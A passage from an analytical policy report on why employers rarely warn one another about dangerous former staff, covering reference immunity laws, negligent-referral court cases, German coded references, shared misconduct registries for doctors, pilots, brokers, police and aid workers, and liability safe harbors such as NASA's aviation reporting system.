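The employer is a fifth as likely to lose as before, but its expected cost has fallen by only two fifths, because it pays its lawyers whether it wins or loses. If judges also dismissed cases sooner and the defence cost fell to $20,000, the expected cost would be only $150, which is still more than hospital A gains by speaking.

Loveland and colleagues also criticise legislators for strengthening the existing legal defences but ignoring the cost of using them. Arizona and Ohio tried to address that cost by making the losing side pay the winner's legal fees. Elder and Gerdes doubt that this helps much. Most former employees could not afford to pay, so the employer would often be awarded fees that it could not collect. The threat of having to pay the employer's fees might also deter people with good claims.

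The laws also leave employers open to some suits. Several, including Florida's, Ohio's and Alaska's, explicitly deny immunity when a reference violates the employee's civil rights. A state also cannot block a claim under federal discrimination law, including a claim that a bad reference was retaliation for a complaint.

Cooper suspected that many employers did not know about the laws, and recommended educating them about the statutes and the low risk of being sued. This would help employers who overestimate that risk, but specialists who know the laws well still recommend caution. In SHRM's *Can Employers Give a Bad Reference for a Former Employee?*, a lawyer describes the statutes accurately and then advises employers to disclose only documented facts, in writing, with the employee's written permission, and to avoid opinions about suitability for a new job. A hospital that followed this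 advice could still report that it dismissed a clerk for falsifying records, but the statutes give it no reason to do so.

Some reformers therefore want disclosure to be mandatory. Long proposed requiring employers in safety-sensitive work to disclose relevant information about dangerous former employees. Elder and Gerdes cite a similar proposal by Deborah Ballam to require disclosure of specified kinds of information. Unlike immunity, either rule would create consequences for employers who stay silent.

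### Liability for misleading praise

Under the theory of negligent referral, courts may hold an employer liable if it gives a misleading reference and foreseeable harm follows at the next workplace. Justice Chin (1997) set out this rule for a majority of the California Supreme Court in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School Dist*. The trial court had dismissed the case before hearing evidence, so the justices had to assume that the allegations were true.

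According to the complaint, officials in three school districts knew of accusations that an administrator had behaved sexually towards pupils. Two of the districts had pushed him to resign. Officials from all three still wrote warm letters for a college placement office to pass on to future employers. One praised his "genuine concern" for students, and another recommended him "without reservation". A fourth district hired him as a vice principal, and a 13-year-old pupil alleged that he molested her in his office.

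The districts argued that the letters contained no false statement, since they never mentioned the accusations, and that nobody expects a letter of recommendation to give the whole truth. The majority disagreed, reasoning that unreserved praise implied the man was safe around female students, which made the letters misleading half-truths. The court held that the writer of a recommendation owes third parties a duty not to misrepresent a former employee's character or qualifications if doing so creates a substantial and foreseeable risk of physical injury. The writer generally owes third parties no such duty if a misleading letter causes no physical injury.

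The districts also warned that liability would lead employers to stop writing references. The court gave employers some reason to do so when it observed that the districts could have avoided liability by disclosing everything, or by writing a "no comment" letter that only confirmed the dates of employment. Of the two, only full disclosure exposes the employer to a suit from the person it describes.

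In *Kadlec Medical Center v. Lakeview Anesthesia Associates* (Reavley, 2008), a federal appeals court applying Louisiana law later considered both kinds of letter on the same facts. Robert Berry was an anaesthetist at Lakeview, a Louisiana hospital, and belonged to the private practice that supplied its anaesthetists. In November 2000, hospital managers found that he was withdrawing excessive amounts of Demerol, an opioid painkiller, without documenting it. The following March, colleagues found him asleep and groggy on duty. His partners fired him in a letter stating that his condition put patients "at significant risk".

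Sixty-eight days after signing that letter, two of the partners recommended Berry to future employers. One called him an excellent clinician and the other recommended him highly. When Kadlec, a hospital in Washington State, considered taking him on, it sent Lakeview a detailed questionnaire with his signed consent. Around that time Lakeview received similar requests about thirteen other doctors and answered them all in full. For Berry it sent a short letter giving only his dates on the medical staff, and blamed the brevity on the volume of inquiries.

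Kadlec took him on. In November 2002, a patient in his care stopped breathing during a routine operation that should have taken fifteen minutes, and was left in a permanent vegetative state. Berry admitted that he had been diverting and using Demerol. Kadlec's insurer paid $7.5 million to settle with her family, then sued those who had supplied his references. A jury awarded $8.24 million and assigned a quarter of the fault to Lakeview, the same share as the two doctors together.

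The appeals court upheld the finding against the doctors, who had misled Kadlec by praising Berry, but sent the amount of damages back to the lower court. It reversed the judgment against the hospital. The hospital's letter was evasive but did not praise Berry, and the court held that the hospital had no duty to disclose what it knew. The judges acknowledged "compelling policy arguments" for such a duty, but they thought it would burden employers and threaten privacy, and they found no case in any state that had imposed one.

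Lakeview had a very strong reason to disclose Berry's drug use. He was an anaesthetist, and Kadlec, his next hospital, asked about him directly, with his written consent. Louisiana already had a law protecting employers who gave honest references, although it may not have covered Lakeview, because Berry belonged to a separate practice and was not clearly Lakeview's employee. Lakeview still stayed silent, and it was not liable to Kadlec for doing so.

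An employer that knows something alarming can therefore praise the person and risk liability to victims, tell the truth and risk a defamation suit, or confirm only the dates of employment and risk very little. Verkerke warned in 1998 that liability for falsely positive references might deter employers from giving references at all. That liability still does some good, because a careful reader should be more suspicious of a bland letter than of a glowing one. But bland letters are so common that Kadlec had little reason to infer much from Lakeview's.

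*Candor After Kadlec*, a law article on the decision, argues that hospitals should expect courts to demand more candour from them than from ordinary businesses, and that a reply like Lakeview's could make a hospital liable in another state. If so, silence would become riskier for hospitals, though probably not for most other employers.

### Compulsory references in Germany

A legislature can also require employers to speak. A few American states did this on a small scale about a century ago, with "service letter" laws that make employers tell departing workers in writing why they left. Verkerke found only three with real force, in Minnesota, Missouri and Montana. Under Minnesota's current law, a dismissed employee has fifteen working days to ask for the reason. The employer must answer truthfully, and the employee cannot sue for defamation over the answer. But the letter goes to the employee,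 and a clerk who falsified records is unlikely to request one or show it to hospital B.

Germany's duty is much broader. According to the law firm Orrick, every employee has a legal right to a written reference and can insist on one that assesses performance and conduct. German employers routinely ask applicants for these letters, so they notice when one is missing. Dau-Schmidt and Finkin suggest that the United States might benefit from a similar system. A legal duty would create the reciprocity they find missing in America, because every employer would receive references from others as well as write them.

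However, employees can sue their employer over what a reference says. It must be truthful without unjustifiably harming the employee's prospects. According to the German news site tünews (2026), employers responded by developing coded language that disguises poor assessments. The phrases correspond roughly to German school grades, which run from 1 (very good) to 6 (inadequate). In examples from the metalworkers' union IG Metall, completing tasks "to our satisfaction overall" means a 5, and completing them "with great diligence and interest" means a 6, presumably because the second phrase praises the effort but omits the result. The union says that coded phrasing is not permitted and advises employees who find it to complain.

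L&E Global's *Employees are not entitled to a reference letter which is not folded* (2018) describes a man who sued because his employer had folded and stapled his reference, which he believed was a signal to readers that the employer was dissatisfied with him. He lost. The settlement of his earlier unfair dismissal claim had entitled him to a reference with the grade "good". Because the grade was negotiated, a later employer could not safely treat it as the old employer's opinion.

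German employees can sue for a better reference but cannot insist on the best, according to the legal translator's blog Transblawg. The screening company Verifile reports that the Federal Labour Court has rejected an automatic presumption that an employee deserves a good assessment. These are practitioners' accounts, and they don't measure how often German references mislead. Still, it is fairly clear that an employer who must write a reference, and could be sued over any criticism in it, has good reason to agree to a rating of "good".

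An experienced reader can probably learn more from a German reference than from a bare confirmation of dates, at least about ordinary performance. German references are less suited to specific warnings. Hospital B could learn from a low grade in the code that hospital A thought poorly of the clerk, but not whether he had been slow, rude or dishonest, or that it should keep him away from patients' records.

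## Did shared records of misconduct work better?

Shared records reach new employers more reliably than job references do, at least where the law requires the new employer to check them. Getting misconduct into the records is less reliable, because employers find ways to avoid making an entry. Some new employers see a bad record and hire the person anyway. These patterns recur in American schemes for doctors, pilots, brokers and police officers, and in an international scheme for aid workers. No study appears to have measured how much harm any of these schemes prevented.

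### Doctors and the 30-day threshold

Congress ordered the creation of the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) in 1986 because a doctor found incompetent at one hospital could easily move to another hospital or state. The data bank opened in 1990. Levine and Wolfe, in *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight*, a study for the campaign group Public Citizen, explain that a hospital must report a doctor when it revokes or restricts the doctor's privileges (permission to treat patients there) for more than 30 days over competence or conduct. Under the NPDB rules, it must also report a doctor who gives up privileges during an investigation or to avoid one. Insurers report malpractice payments, and licensing boards report their disciplinary actions.

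Hospitals must also search the data bank when a doctor applies for privileges and every two years afterwards, according to NPDB's *Hospitals*. Licensing boards and some other health organisations may search it, but the public can't see doctors' names.

The 1986 law gives hospitals more protection than a reference immunity statute does. People who take part in disciplining a doctor are immune from damages if they reasonably believe that they are improving care, make a reasonable effort to get the facts, and give the doctor notice and a hearing. A hospital that persistently fails to report can lose this immunity for three years, but by November 2008, 18 years after the data bank opened, none had. Congress tried to use this threat to raise *S*, the loss from staying silent in the earlier inequality, but the threat adds almost nothing to *S* if nobody carries it out.

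Hospitals reported far fewer doctors than expected. Before the data bank opened, the government expected 5,000 hospital reports a year and the American Medical Association expected 10,000. Levine and Wolfe found an average of 650 a year. By the end of 2007, 2,845 of 5,823 hospitals (49%) had never reported a doctor. The share has hardly changed since. Pulitzer Center's *She Felt 'Like a Human Septic Tank.'* (2023), an investigation by the news site Gothamist, gives the agency's figure as roughly 45% after 33 years.

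Some of these hospitals may have had nothing to report. The data bank held 11,221 hospital reports at the end of 2007, or 1.93 per hospital. If each report had been equally likely to come from any hospital, about 15% of hospitals (*e*^(−1.93)) would have had none by chance. The actual share was more than three times that. Small hospitals with few doctors must account for part of the difference, which would fit with largely rural South Dakota, where 75% had never reported. But 48% had never reported in Massachusetts, against 25% in neighbouring Connecticut, and hospital size is a less obvious explanation for that gap.

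A hospital that never disciplines anyone also has nothing to report. Levine and Wolfe describe Redding Medical Center in California, where two doctors performed unnecessary heart surgery on hundreds of patients between 1992 and 2002. The hospital did not review their work, partly because one of the doctors was eminent and the operations brought in money.

Other hospitals discipline doctors but keep the penalties too short to be reportable. According to a government-funded study cited by Levine and Wolfe, hospitals imposed penalties of less than 31 days to avoid a report. In 2004 an Oklahoma hospital suspended an obstetrician and opened an investigation, then wrote to him that it had nothing to report because it had resolved the matter within 30 days. The law firm Horty Springer (2017) received a question about a hospital that had suspended a doctor for four days as a precaution and was considering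 a further suspension of exactly 30 days. The questioner asked whether the two would add up to a reportable 34 days.

The data bank can't show how common this is, because it only includes suspensions longer than 30 days and a cluster at 29 and 30 days would not appear in it. If hospitals do shorten suspensions to avoid reporting them, the threshold also makes patients less safe directly, because a doctor who would have been away for two months is back after one.

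A doctor's resignation can also keep problems out of shared records. The same obstetrician later worked at Craig General, also in Oklahoma, where the medical director kept a private file on at least eight of his cases. After another patient was injured, the director wrote to the obstetrician that he would no longer perform one type of operation, "the privilege of which you have voluntarily denied yourself". Because the limit was voluntary and the director's inquiry was informal, the hospital did not have to report either. The obstetrician then resigned. According to a lawyer's account in court records, the hospital agreed to tell anyone who asked that he had been in good standing.

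Robert Oshel, who worked at the data bank for 15 years, told Gothamist that hospital staff sometimes warn doctors to resign before an investigation starts. He also described a "corporate shield" for malpractice settlements, in which the hospital pays and the parties leave the doctor's name out, so nothing goes on the doctor's record. The duty to report discipline also doesn't cover nurses such as Charles Cullen. Hospitals may report nurses, but the lawyer Sarah Coyne warns in *NPDB Reporting Protected by Law in Some Cases, Gray Areas Problematic* that hospitals have less legal protection when they do.

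Public Citizen's *HHS Has Failed to Report Nearly Two-Thirds of Its Medical Malpractice Payments* found that, for over two decades, the health department that runs the data bank also did not report most of the malpractice payments it made on behalf of its own practitioners.

Searching has gone much better. In 2007 users made 3.8 million searches, at $4.75 each, and 14% of them matched a record. Hospitals, which are required to search, made only a third of the searches. The rest were optional, so many organisations evidently find the data bank worth paying for. The agency estimated from a national survey that new information from the data bank affected 48,075 decisions about licensing, credentials or membership in one year. This estimate is the best evidence that anyone acts on the records, but it relies on users' own accounts and does not show whether patients were safer. Most of the matches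 probably concerned malpractice payments and licensing actions, since 11,221 hospital reports could hardly have produced over half a million matches in a year.

### Pilots who left jobs off the form

In the American system, employers hand over routine records on every pilot, so there is no equivalent of the 30-day threshold. The Pilot Records Improvement Act of 1996 required an airline to request a pilot's records from employers of the previous five years before the pilot could start flying for it. The pilot had to consent in writing, and could see the records and submit corrections. The Act also barred most lawsuits against employers for supplying the records, with an exception for information they knew to be false.

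Two crashes exposed gaps in this system. In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The captain had failed several flight tests before Colgan hired him and had not disclosed all of them. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had records of the failures, but the 1996 law did not require airlines to ask for them. In 2010 Congress told the FAA to build a central database.

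The database was still unfinished in February 2019, when an Atlas Air cargo jet crashed in Texas and killed all three people on board. The first officer had struggled in training at several airlines and had left two of them off his application, so Atlas had no reason to ask those two for his records. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, listed the FAA's delay in setting up the database among the contributing factors.

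The final rule came two years later, and FAA (2021) credited the families of the Colgan victims with bringing it about. Under FAA's *Pilot Records Database* (2021), airlines and certain other operators must report their pilots' records, and airlines must review an applicant's record before the pilot begins work. The database keeps records for the pilot's whole life instead of five years. An applicant can no longer hide a job by omitting it if the old employer has reported it. A hiring employer needs the pilot's consent to see the records, according to Flying's *FAA Publishes Final Rule on New Pilot Records Database Regulations*. Operators had a little over three years to comply in full, according to AOPA's *FAA releases final rule on pilot records database*.

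Routine reporting is more burdensome than reporting only the bad cases. NBAA, the trade association for business aviation, and its members made almost 800 submissions on the proposal. They objected to the record-keeping burden and to the inclusion of comments by the examiners who test pilots. The second objection has some merit, because examiners who expect every future employer to read their comments may write blander ones, as German employers do in their references.

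Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of the database. Fatal airline crashes are so rare in the United States that comparing accident rates before and after 2021 probably wouldn't detect any effect the database had. The two crashes are good evidence of how information went missing, but weaker evidence that complete records would have prevented the crashes.

### Brokers with public records

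When a stockbroker leaves a firm, the firm has 30 days to file a termination notice called Form U5 with FINRA, the body that regulates American brokers. If the firm dismissed the broker, it must explain why. The next firm has to review the notice. FINRA also publishes much of each broker's disciplinary history on BrokerCheck, a free website that clients can use.

Visible records of misconduct did not keep most offending financial advisers out of the industry. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, studied advisers across the United States from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7% had a record of misconduct. About a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct. In a 2016 draft, Egan and colleagues reported that 44% of those who lost their jobs found new ones in financial services, within a year according to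 the trade publication International Adviser. So out of every 100 advisers caught in misconduct, about 50 kept their jobs and another 22 soon found work elsewhere in the industry.

The records would have been useful to firms that hired advisers with past misconduct, since these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. The records did make some difference, as advisers with recent misconduct spent longer out of work and moved to less reputable firms. Egan and colleagues found that firms with persistent misconduct coexist with clean ones, and suggest that firms with persistent misconduct can survive by serving clients who are less likely to check. The study does not isolate the effect of BrokerCheck, because it has no comparison group of advisers without public records.

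Termination notices have also led to many defamation claims. Brokers often take clients with them, so the old firm, unlike hospital A, has a commercial reason to write something damaging. In *Rosenberg v. MetLife* (2007), New York's highest court gave statements in these notices absolute privilege, so a broker there cannot sue for defamation even over a malicious lie. Many other states apply only qualified privilege. Absolute privilege should encourage frankness, but it also removes the main penalty for false warnings, which was Verkerke's worry about references.

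Firms can also say too little. In 2010 FINRA reminded them that a notice must contain enough detail for a reader to understand why the person left. A firm does not have to explain a departure it labels "voluntary", although the form has separate questions about allegations such as fraud.

Brokers can have customer complaints removed from their records, which is called expungement. The broker asks arbitrators to find, for example, that the complaint was false, and a court then confirms their decision. A customer who has already settled has little reason to contest the request, so the arbitrators may hear only the broker's side. *Deleting Misconduct* (Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob, 2021) found that brokers who had won an expungement were more likely than the average broker to commit misconduct later. If expungement removed only baseless complaints, these brokers should have had roughly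 average records afterwards. The process therefore seems to delete information that would help an employer or client, though this does not show that any particular complaint was true. In 2023 FINRA tightened the rules, and many requests now need the unanimous agreement of three specially trained arbitrators.

### Police departments that hire dismissed officers

Grunwald and Rappaport (2020), in *The Wandering Officer*, studied police officers who lose a job at one department and find another elsewhere. Their data cover some 98,000 full-time officers at about 500 Florida agencies over 30 years, according to University of Chicago Law School's *John Rappaport Interviewed in The Washington Post*. In any given year, about 1,100 serving officers, or 3%, had previously been fired by another agency in the state. According to the news site TribLive, they found that such officers lose their jobs about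 twice as often as others. These officers are also more likely to draw complaints of a "moral character violation".

The data do not include the exact reasons departments fired these officers. Departments may watch officers with a known dismissal more closely, or fire them more readily, which would raise the rate of second dismissals even if these officers behaved no differently from others. The complaints suggest this is not the whole explanation, although closer supervision could also lead to more complaints.

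Better information might not stop departments from hiring dismissed officers. Grunwald and Rappaport discuss several possible reasons for the hiring: departments may lack information, fail to appreciate the risk, have too few better applicants, benefit from hiring a dismissed officer, or leave others to bear much of the cost of misconduct. A small department with a vacancy may knowingly hire a dismissed officer who is experienced and doesn't need training. A shared record helps only with the lack of information, and perhaps with the failure to appreciate the risk.

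An association of state police-standards agencies runs the main national record, the National Decertification Index. It lists officers whose state has revoked their certification to work as police. Dismissed officers aren't listed unless the state also takes action, and states choose whether to participate. California had no power to decertify officers until it passed a law in 2021. The officers in the Florida study were working full time, so presumably nearly all of them still had valid certification and the index would have missed them.

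In 2022, President Biden ordered a database of misconduct by federal law enforcement officers. The Justice Department launched it in December 2023 as the National Law Enforcement Accountability Database. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department shut the database down. It had run for little more than a year, which was too short a time to learn whether it changed hiring.

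### Aid agencies without a law

International aid agencies set up the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme in 2019, after newspapers revealed that Oxfam had allowed staff accused of sexual exploitation in Haiti to resign quietly. The scheme's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that members promise to ask a candidate's employers over at least the past five years about sexual exploitation, abuse or harassment, and to answer when others ask them. The scheme's form covers both established misconduct and investigations still in progress. The candidate has to consent, and the previous employer answers the new one directly, without a central database. Membership is free and voluntary, and members can leave at any time.

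Members thus get the reciprocity that Dau-Schmidt and Finkin found missing among American employers. An agency that answers questions about its former staff can expect answers about its recruits. The numbers have grown quickly. Misconduct Disclosure Scheme's *Stopping perpetrators of sexual misconduct moving between organisations undetected* gives the latest totals as over 380 organisations, more than 220,000 checks and 677 rejected applications. (The annual report of its host, CHS Alliance, has 667 rejections.)

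The Misconduct Disclosure Scheme's *Implementation Data* reports that members made 87,084 recruitments from 2019 to 2023 and rejected 385 candidates, about one for every 226 recruitments. Former employers answered 69% of requests for information about sexual misconduct in the first year and 87% over the whole period. These rates are much higher than the SHRM survey's figures on violent or bizarre behaviour. The questions and the employers differ, but a standard form and a promise to reply probably help.

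The 385 rejections include candidates turned down because information was missing, for example because a former employer would not answer. The published figures don't separate these from candidates with a finding against them, so the total can't be read as the number of abusers caught. Some of the 385 might have failed other checks anyway, and others may have found work with an agency outside the scheme. CHS Alliance's *Misconduct Disclosure Scheme prevents hundreds of potential SEAH cases* (2024) claims more in its title than the data can support, but it makes a convincing case that the checks can find people with a disciplinary record but no police record.

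The scheme also provides some evidence about the fear of being sued. It recorded no upheld complaints or lawsuits in its first five years, across 119,517 answers, but most of those answers were harmless. If about 385 were damaging, the absence of lawsuits would still be statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 lawsuit per 130 damaging answers. The record is reassuring, but it does not rule out the 1 in 200 chance in the earlier invented example.

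*The UK's approach to safeguarding in the humanitarian sector*, a review by Britain's aid watchdog, ICAI, found that agencies hesitate to share allegations they could not substantiate, and may have nothing to share if someone leaves before an investigation ends. Agencies also used misconduct checks mainly for staff recruited internationally, though local staff make up most of the workforce. One person told the reviewers that the checks were a "narrow solution to a narrow problem". ICAI's *The UK's approach to safeguarding in the humanitarian sector follow-up summary report* judged that the screening schemes Britain supported had yet to show sustained results. An advisory panel of the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme recommended that members commit to finishing investigations even when the person being investigated resigns.

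Members can also fail to keep their promises without anyone noticing. Oxfam was among the first 15 charities to join the scheme (Webber, 2020, *Aid agencies urged to join staff misconduct data sharing scheme*). *Oxfam investigated over vetting failures, eight years after Haiti scandal* (O'Neill, 2026) reported that the charity regulator had found "systemic vetting failures" there. An insider claimed that 45% of about 600 new staff and volunteers in Britain lacked properly completed references and criminal-record checks. Oxfam disputed the numbers. In its public response, it said that it had found and reported the problem itself, and was confident that it had recruited nobody it should have turned away. It isn't clear how many of the missing references were checks under the scheme.

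### A ban on helping

In 2015, Congress told states that receive federal education money to forbid schools and their staff from helping a colleague get a new job if they know, or have probable cause to believe, that the person committed sexual misconduct with a minor or student. It did not require a record of misconduct. The law exempts the routine transfer of personnel files, according to the text reproduced in *Section 8546 of the Elementary and Secondary Education Act* (Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education). *Prohibition on aiding and abetting sexual abuse* (U.S. Code, 2015) leaves the specific measures to the states. A federal study found that 19 states made or revised laws or policies in response, according to *Preventing the Aiding and Abetting of Adult Sexual Misconduct in K-12 Schools* (REMS TA Center, 2023).

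The principal in Verkerke's example, who gave an accused teacher a warm letter of recommendation, would probably break such a rule, but one who only confirmed the teacher's dates of employment probably would not. Like liability for negligent referral, the federal ban discourages misleading praise but doesn't require a warning. Some states have gone further by requiring disclosures from former employers or banning agreements to suppress information.

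### What goes with use and what goes with evasion

| Scheme | What creates a record | Who looks | Main ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Discipline over 30 days, malpractice payments, licensing actions | Hospitals must; boards and some others may | Short suspensions, "voluntary" limits, early resignation |
| Pilots | Routine employment, training and test records | Airlines must, before the pilot starts | Omitting past employers (under the 1996 law) |
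| Brokers | Every departure, plus complaints and discipline | Hiring firms must; the public may see part | Vague notices, expungement |
| Police | A state's decision to decertify | Departments may, and in some states must | Leaving before the state acts |
| Aid workers | Established sexual misconduct or an open investigation | Members promise to ask | Resigning before a finding |

Evasion seems to depend mainly on whether the old employer controls the event that creates the record. A hospital decides whether a suspension lasts 30 days or 31, and whether to call its inquiry an investigation. An airline that has to send in every pilot's training results, good and bad, has far fewer ways to avoid reporting. Routine records also reveal less about the employer's opinion, so sending them is less of an accusation. This is an inference from a handful of schemes in very different professions, and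 aviation has a far more intrusive regulator than most of them. But it fits how people got round each scheme better than differences in legal protection do, since hospitals had generous immunity and still avoided reporting.

Heavy use of shared records is associated with a duty to check them before hiring, but also with other factors. Most searches of the doctors' data bank are optional, which suggests that a cheap central search attracts users even without compulsion. Central storage also lets recruiters find a former employer's records when the applicant hides that job. The aid agencies' scheme is more vulnerable to such concealment, because recruiters normally rely on the candidate to tell them which employers to ask.

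Looking at a record does not oblige anyone to act on it. Brokerages and police departments hire people they know have been dismissed before, and licensing boards can also fail to act. Levine, Oshel and Wolfe found in *State Medical Boards Fail to Discipline Doctors With Hospital Actions Against Them* that of 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had restricted or revoked their privileges, only 45% had also faced action from a state licensing board. Some of the other cases may not have justified board action, but one doctor in their earlier data had nine hospital reports and no action by any board.

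### Seeing, disputing and clearing a record

A wrong entry in a shared record can do more damage than a bad reference, because every future employer may see it. Doctors can search the data bank for their own reports and ask the health department to review one they dispute, but the review is narrow. In *Doe v. Rodgers, Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2023), a doctor argued to the Supreme Court that it denies due process, while the report effectively shuts people out of their profession. That is one side's argument, but a report can do real harm to a career, which gives doctors a strong reason to fight it or negotiate to avoid it.

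Pilots have to consent to each release and can review their records first, but a pilot who refuses consent is unlikely to get the job. Aid workers are in a similar position, and have no central record to correct if a former employer makes a mistake. Devex's *Global aid worker register to prevent abuse risks doing more harm* accepts that employers should check for past misconduct, but argues that the sector's screening initiatives together risk undermining basic fairness. The scheme's response is that there is "very limited evidence of stunted careers", and that employers share information only if they have some confidence in it. It doesn't publish data on how often that information is wrong.

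Brokers have had the strongest right to clear their names, and the expungement study suggests that it was too strong. The hearing was more of a problem than the right itself. The broker had a career at stake and the customer had usually been paid, so often nobody at the hearing had a reason to defend the record. A fair process for removing false entries needs someone whose job is to argue for keeping accurate ones.

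## Which liability safe harbors have increased reporting?

Aviation offers the strongest evidence that a safe harbor increased reporting. Pilots and other aviation workers send NASA roughly 100,000 safety reports a year, partly because a prompt report can spare them a penalty. Results elsewhere are weaker. Companies left the US government's main system for sharing information about cyber threats, even though the law protected them for taking part. Under a leniency policy, polluters reported mostly minor violations, and laws meant to protect doctors who apologise seem to have led to more lawsuits against some of them.

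These schemes protect against different risks, and hospital A faces several. It might be sued, and its report might be used as evidence against it. A regulator might fine it for the altered records. If it had sent the report to a government agency, a journalist might obtain the report through a public-records request. If several hospitals discussed the agent and then all dropped it, the developer might accuse them of breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

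| Scheme | Regulator's penalty | Civil liability | Use as evidence | Public-records release | Antitrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Waived on conditions | No change | Regulator mostly cannot use reports | NASA removes names first | No change |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Limits on regulators' use | No suits over the sharing itself | Existing privileges survive | Exempt | Exempt |
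| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act | No change | No change | Privileged | Exempt | No change |
| Environmental audit policy | Reduced | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| State apology laws for doctors | No change | No change | Expressions of sympathy inadmissible | No change | No change |

None of the five removes liability for the original harm. A patient whom hospital A had injured could still sue under any of them.

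### When confessing pays

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when someone who has broken a rule will admit it to the authorities. Let *s* be the penalty for those who stay silent and are caught, *c* the chance of being caught, and *r* the penalty for those who report themselves. Reporting brings *r* for certain, while silence costs *c* × *s* on average. Somebody who cares only about the average cost will therefore report only if

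*r* ≤ *c* × *s*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator would fine hospital A $100,000 for the altered records and has a one in ten chance of discovering them. Staying silent would cost the hospital $10,000 on average. With a 75% discount for reporting, it would pay a certain $25,000, so it would stay silent. The discount would have to be at least 90% for reporting to cost no more than silence. If the chance of discovery were one in two, a 50% discount would be enough.

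When nobody is likely to find out, even a complete waiver gives the hospital no positive reason to report, because its expected penalty is close to zero either way. The staff time needed to write a report would then be enough to keep it silent. Lawsuits are a further deterrent. If reporting adds *x* to the hospital's expected litigation costs, the condition becomes *r* + *x* ≤ *c* × *s*. With a one in ten chance of discovery and *x* at $15,000, the hospital stays silent even if the regulator waives the whole fine.

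Leniency need not weaken deterrence. Kaplow and Shavell show that if the regulator sets the penalty for those who confess (*r*) equal to the chance of punishment (*c*) times the penalty for those who don't (*s*), people have the same incentive to obey the rule as before, and the regulator saves the cost of investigating those who confess. They give several reasons why many people don't report. Actual discounts are often modest even where the chance of punishment is far below one. Some people know they are unlikely to be caught, while others may underestimate the risk or not know that they broke a rule.

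The model concerns reports to an authority that can punish the reporter. When hospital A warns hospital B, no one reduces hospital A's penalty in return, so detection matters only if hospital A can be penalised for staying silent.

### Pilots and the ten-day rule

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

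The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised limited immunity to people who filed reports. But pilots were wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend their licences, so within months the FAA agreed that NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, would receive and analyse the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976, and the FAA still pays for most of it.

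A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can send NASA an account of what happened. The form has a strip with the pilot's name and contact details. NASA's analysts may call the pilot for more information. They then date-stamp the strip, send it back and remove identifying details from the report. NASA keeps no copy of the name, so the returned strip is the pilot's proof of having reported. The analysts alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards and publish many of the de-identified reports in a searchable database.

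The FAA can still record a violation against the pilot for the same event, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot meets its conditions. The pilot must have sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it, and must have had no violation on record with the FAA in the previous five years. The violation must have been inadvertent, must not have involved a crime or an accident, and must not reveal that the pilot is unfit to fly. NASA passes reports about crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

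Because of the deadline, pilots usually have to decide whether to report before they know whether the FAA will act. Radar records many altitude errors and a controller may have noticed, so an error could well be detected, while reporting only requires filling in a form. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, *r* is close to zero and *c* is not. Because only inadvertent violations qualify, a full waiver also gives pilots little encouragement to break rules on purpose.

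Some reports describe fatigue or a confusing chart and involve no violation, so the wish to avoid a penalty can't explain them. Their writers may simply want somebody to fix the problem, and NASA makes it easy and safe to report it. Nobody has run the system without the waiver, so it's hard to tell how much of the reporting is due to immunity and how much to trust in NASA. The FAA's early experience suggests that immunity alone was not enough while the regulator held the reports.

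NASA warns users of the database not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how often things go wrong. Suppose pilots make 1,000 altitude errors in one year and report 10% of them, or 100. The next year, controllers get software that flags such errors automatically. Pilots take more care and make only 900 errors, but they report 20% of them, or 180, because they now expect to be caught. Reports have risen by 80% even though errors have fallen by 10%. The reports are useful for learning *how* errors happen, and a single good one can reveal a misleading chart. They can't provide an accident rate, because the system doesn't collect complete counts of accidents and flights.

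### Sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a closer legal precedent for a warning from hospital A to hospital B, because it protects companies that share information with one another as well as with the government. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a malicious website, and measures for defending against attacks. The Act's main protections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), are that companies following its procedures are exempt from antitrust liability and from lawsuits over the sharing, and that public-records laws do not apply to what they share. In return, companies must remove personal information that is unrelated to the threat.

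According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*, the Act also lets companies share information without giving up legal privilege over it. Regulators may not use shared indicators to take action against a company's lawful activities, although the statute, as published by govinfo, allows them to use the information to develop new rules for computer systems. The Act creates no duty to share information about a threat or to warn anyone about it, according to FindLaw's *6 U.S.C. § 1505*.

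The government's main channel for this information is Automated Indicator Sharing, which passes indicators between participants' computers in real time. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, reports that the number of participants outside the federal government rose from 74 in 2016 to 252 in 2020. It then fell to 71 in 2023 and recovered slightly to 87 in 2024. The legal protections were in force throughout, so they can't explain the fall. The inspector general partly blamed inadequate outreach.

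The number of indicators varied even more. It fell from about 12 million in 2020 to 810,000 in 2022, mostly because one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million stopped contributing. In 2024 it was back above 10 million, with more than 8 million coming from one private company that had joined that March. Because one or two contributors can account for most of the total, it is a poor guide to how willing companies are to share.

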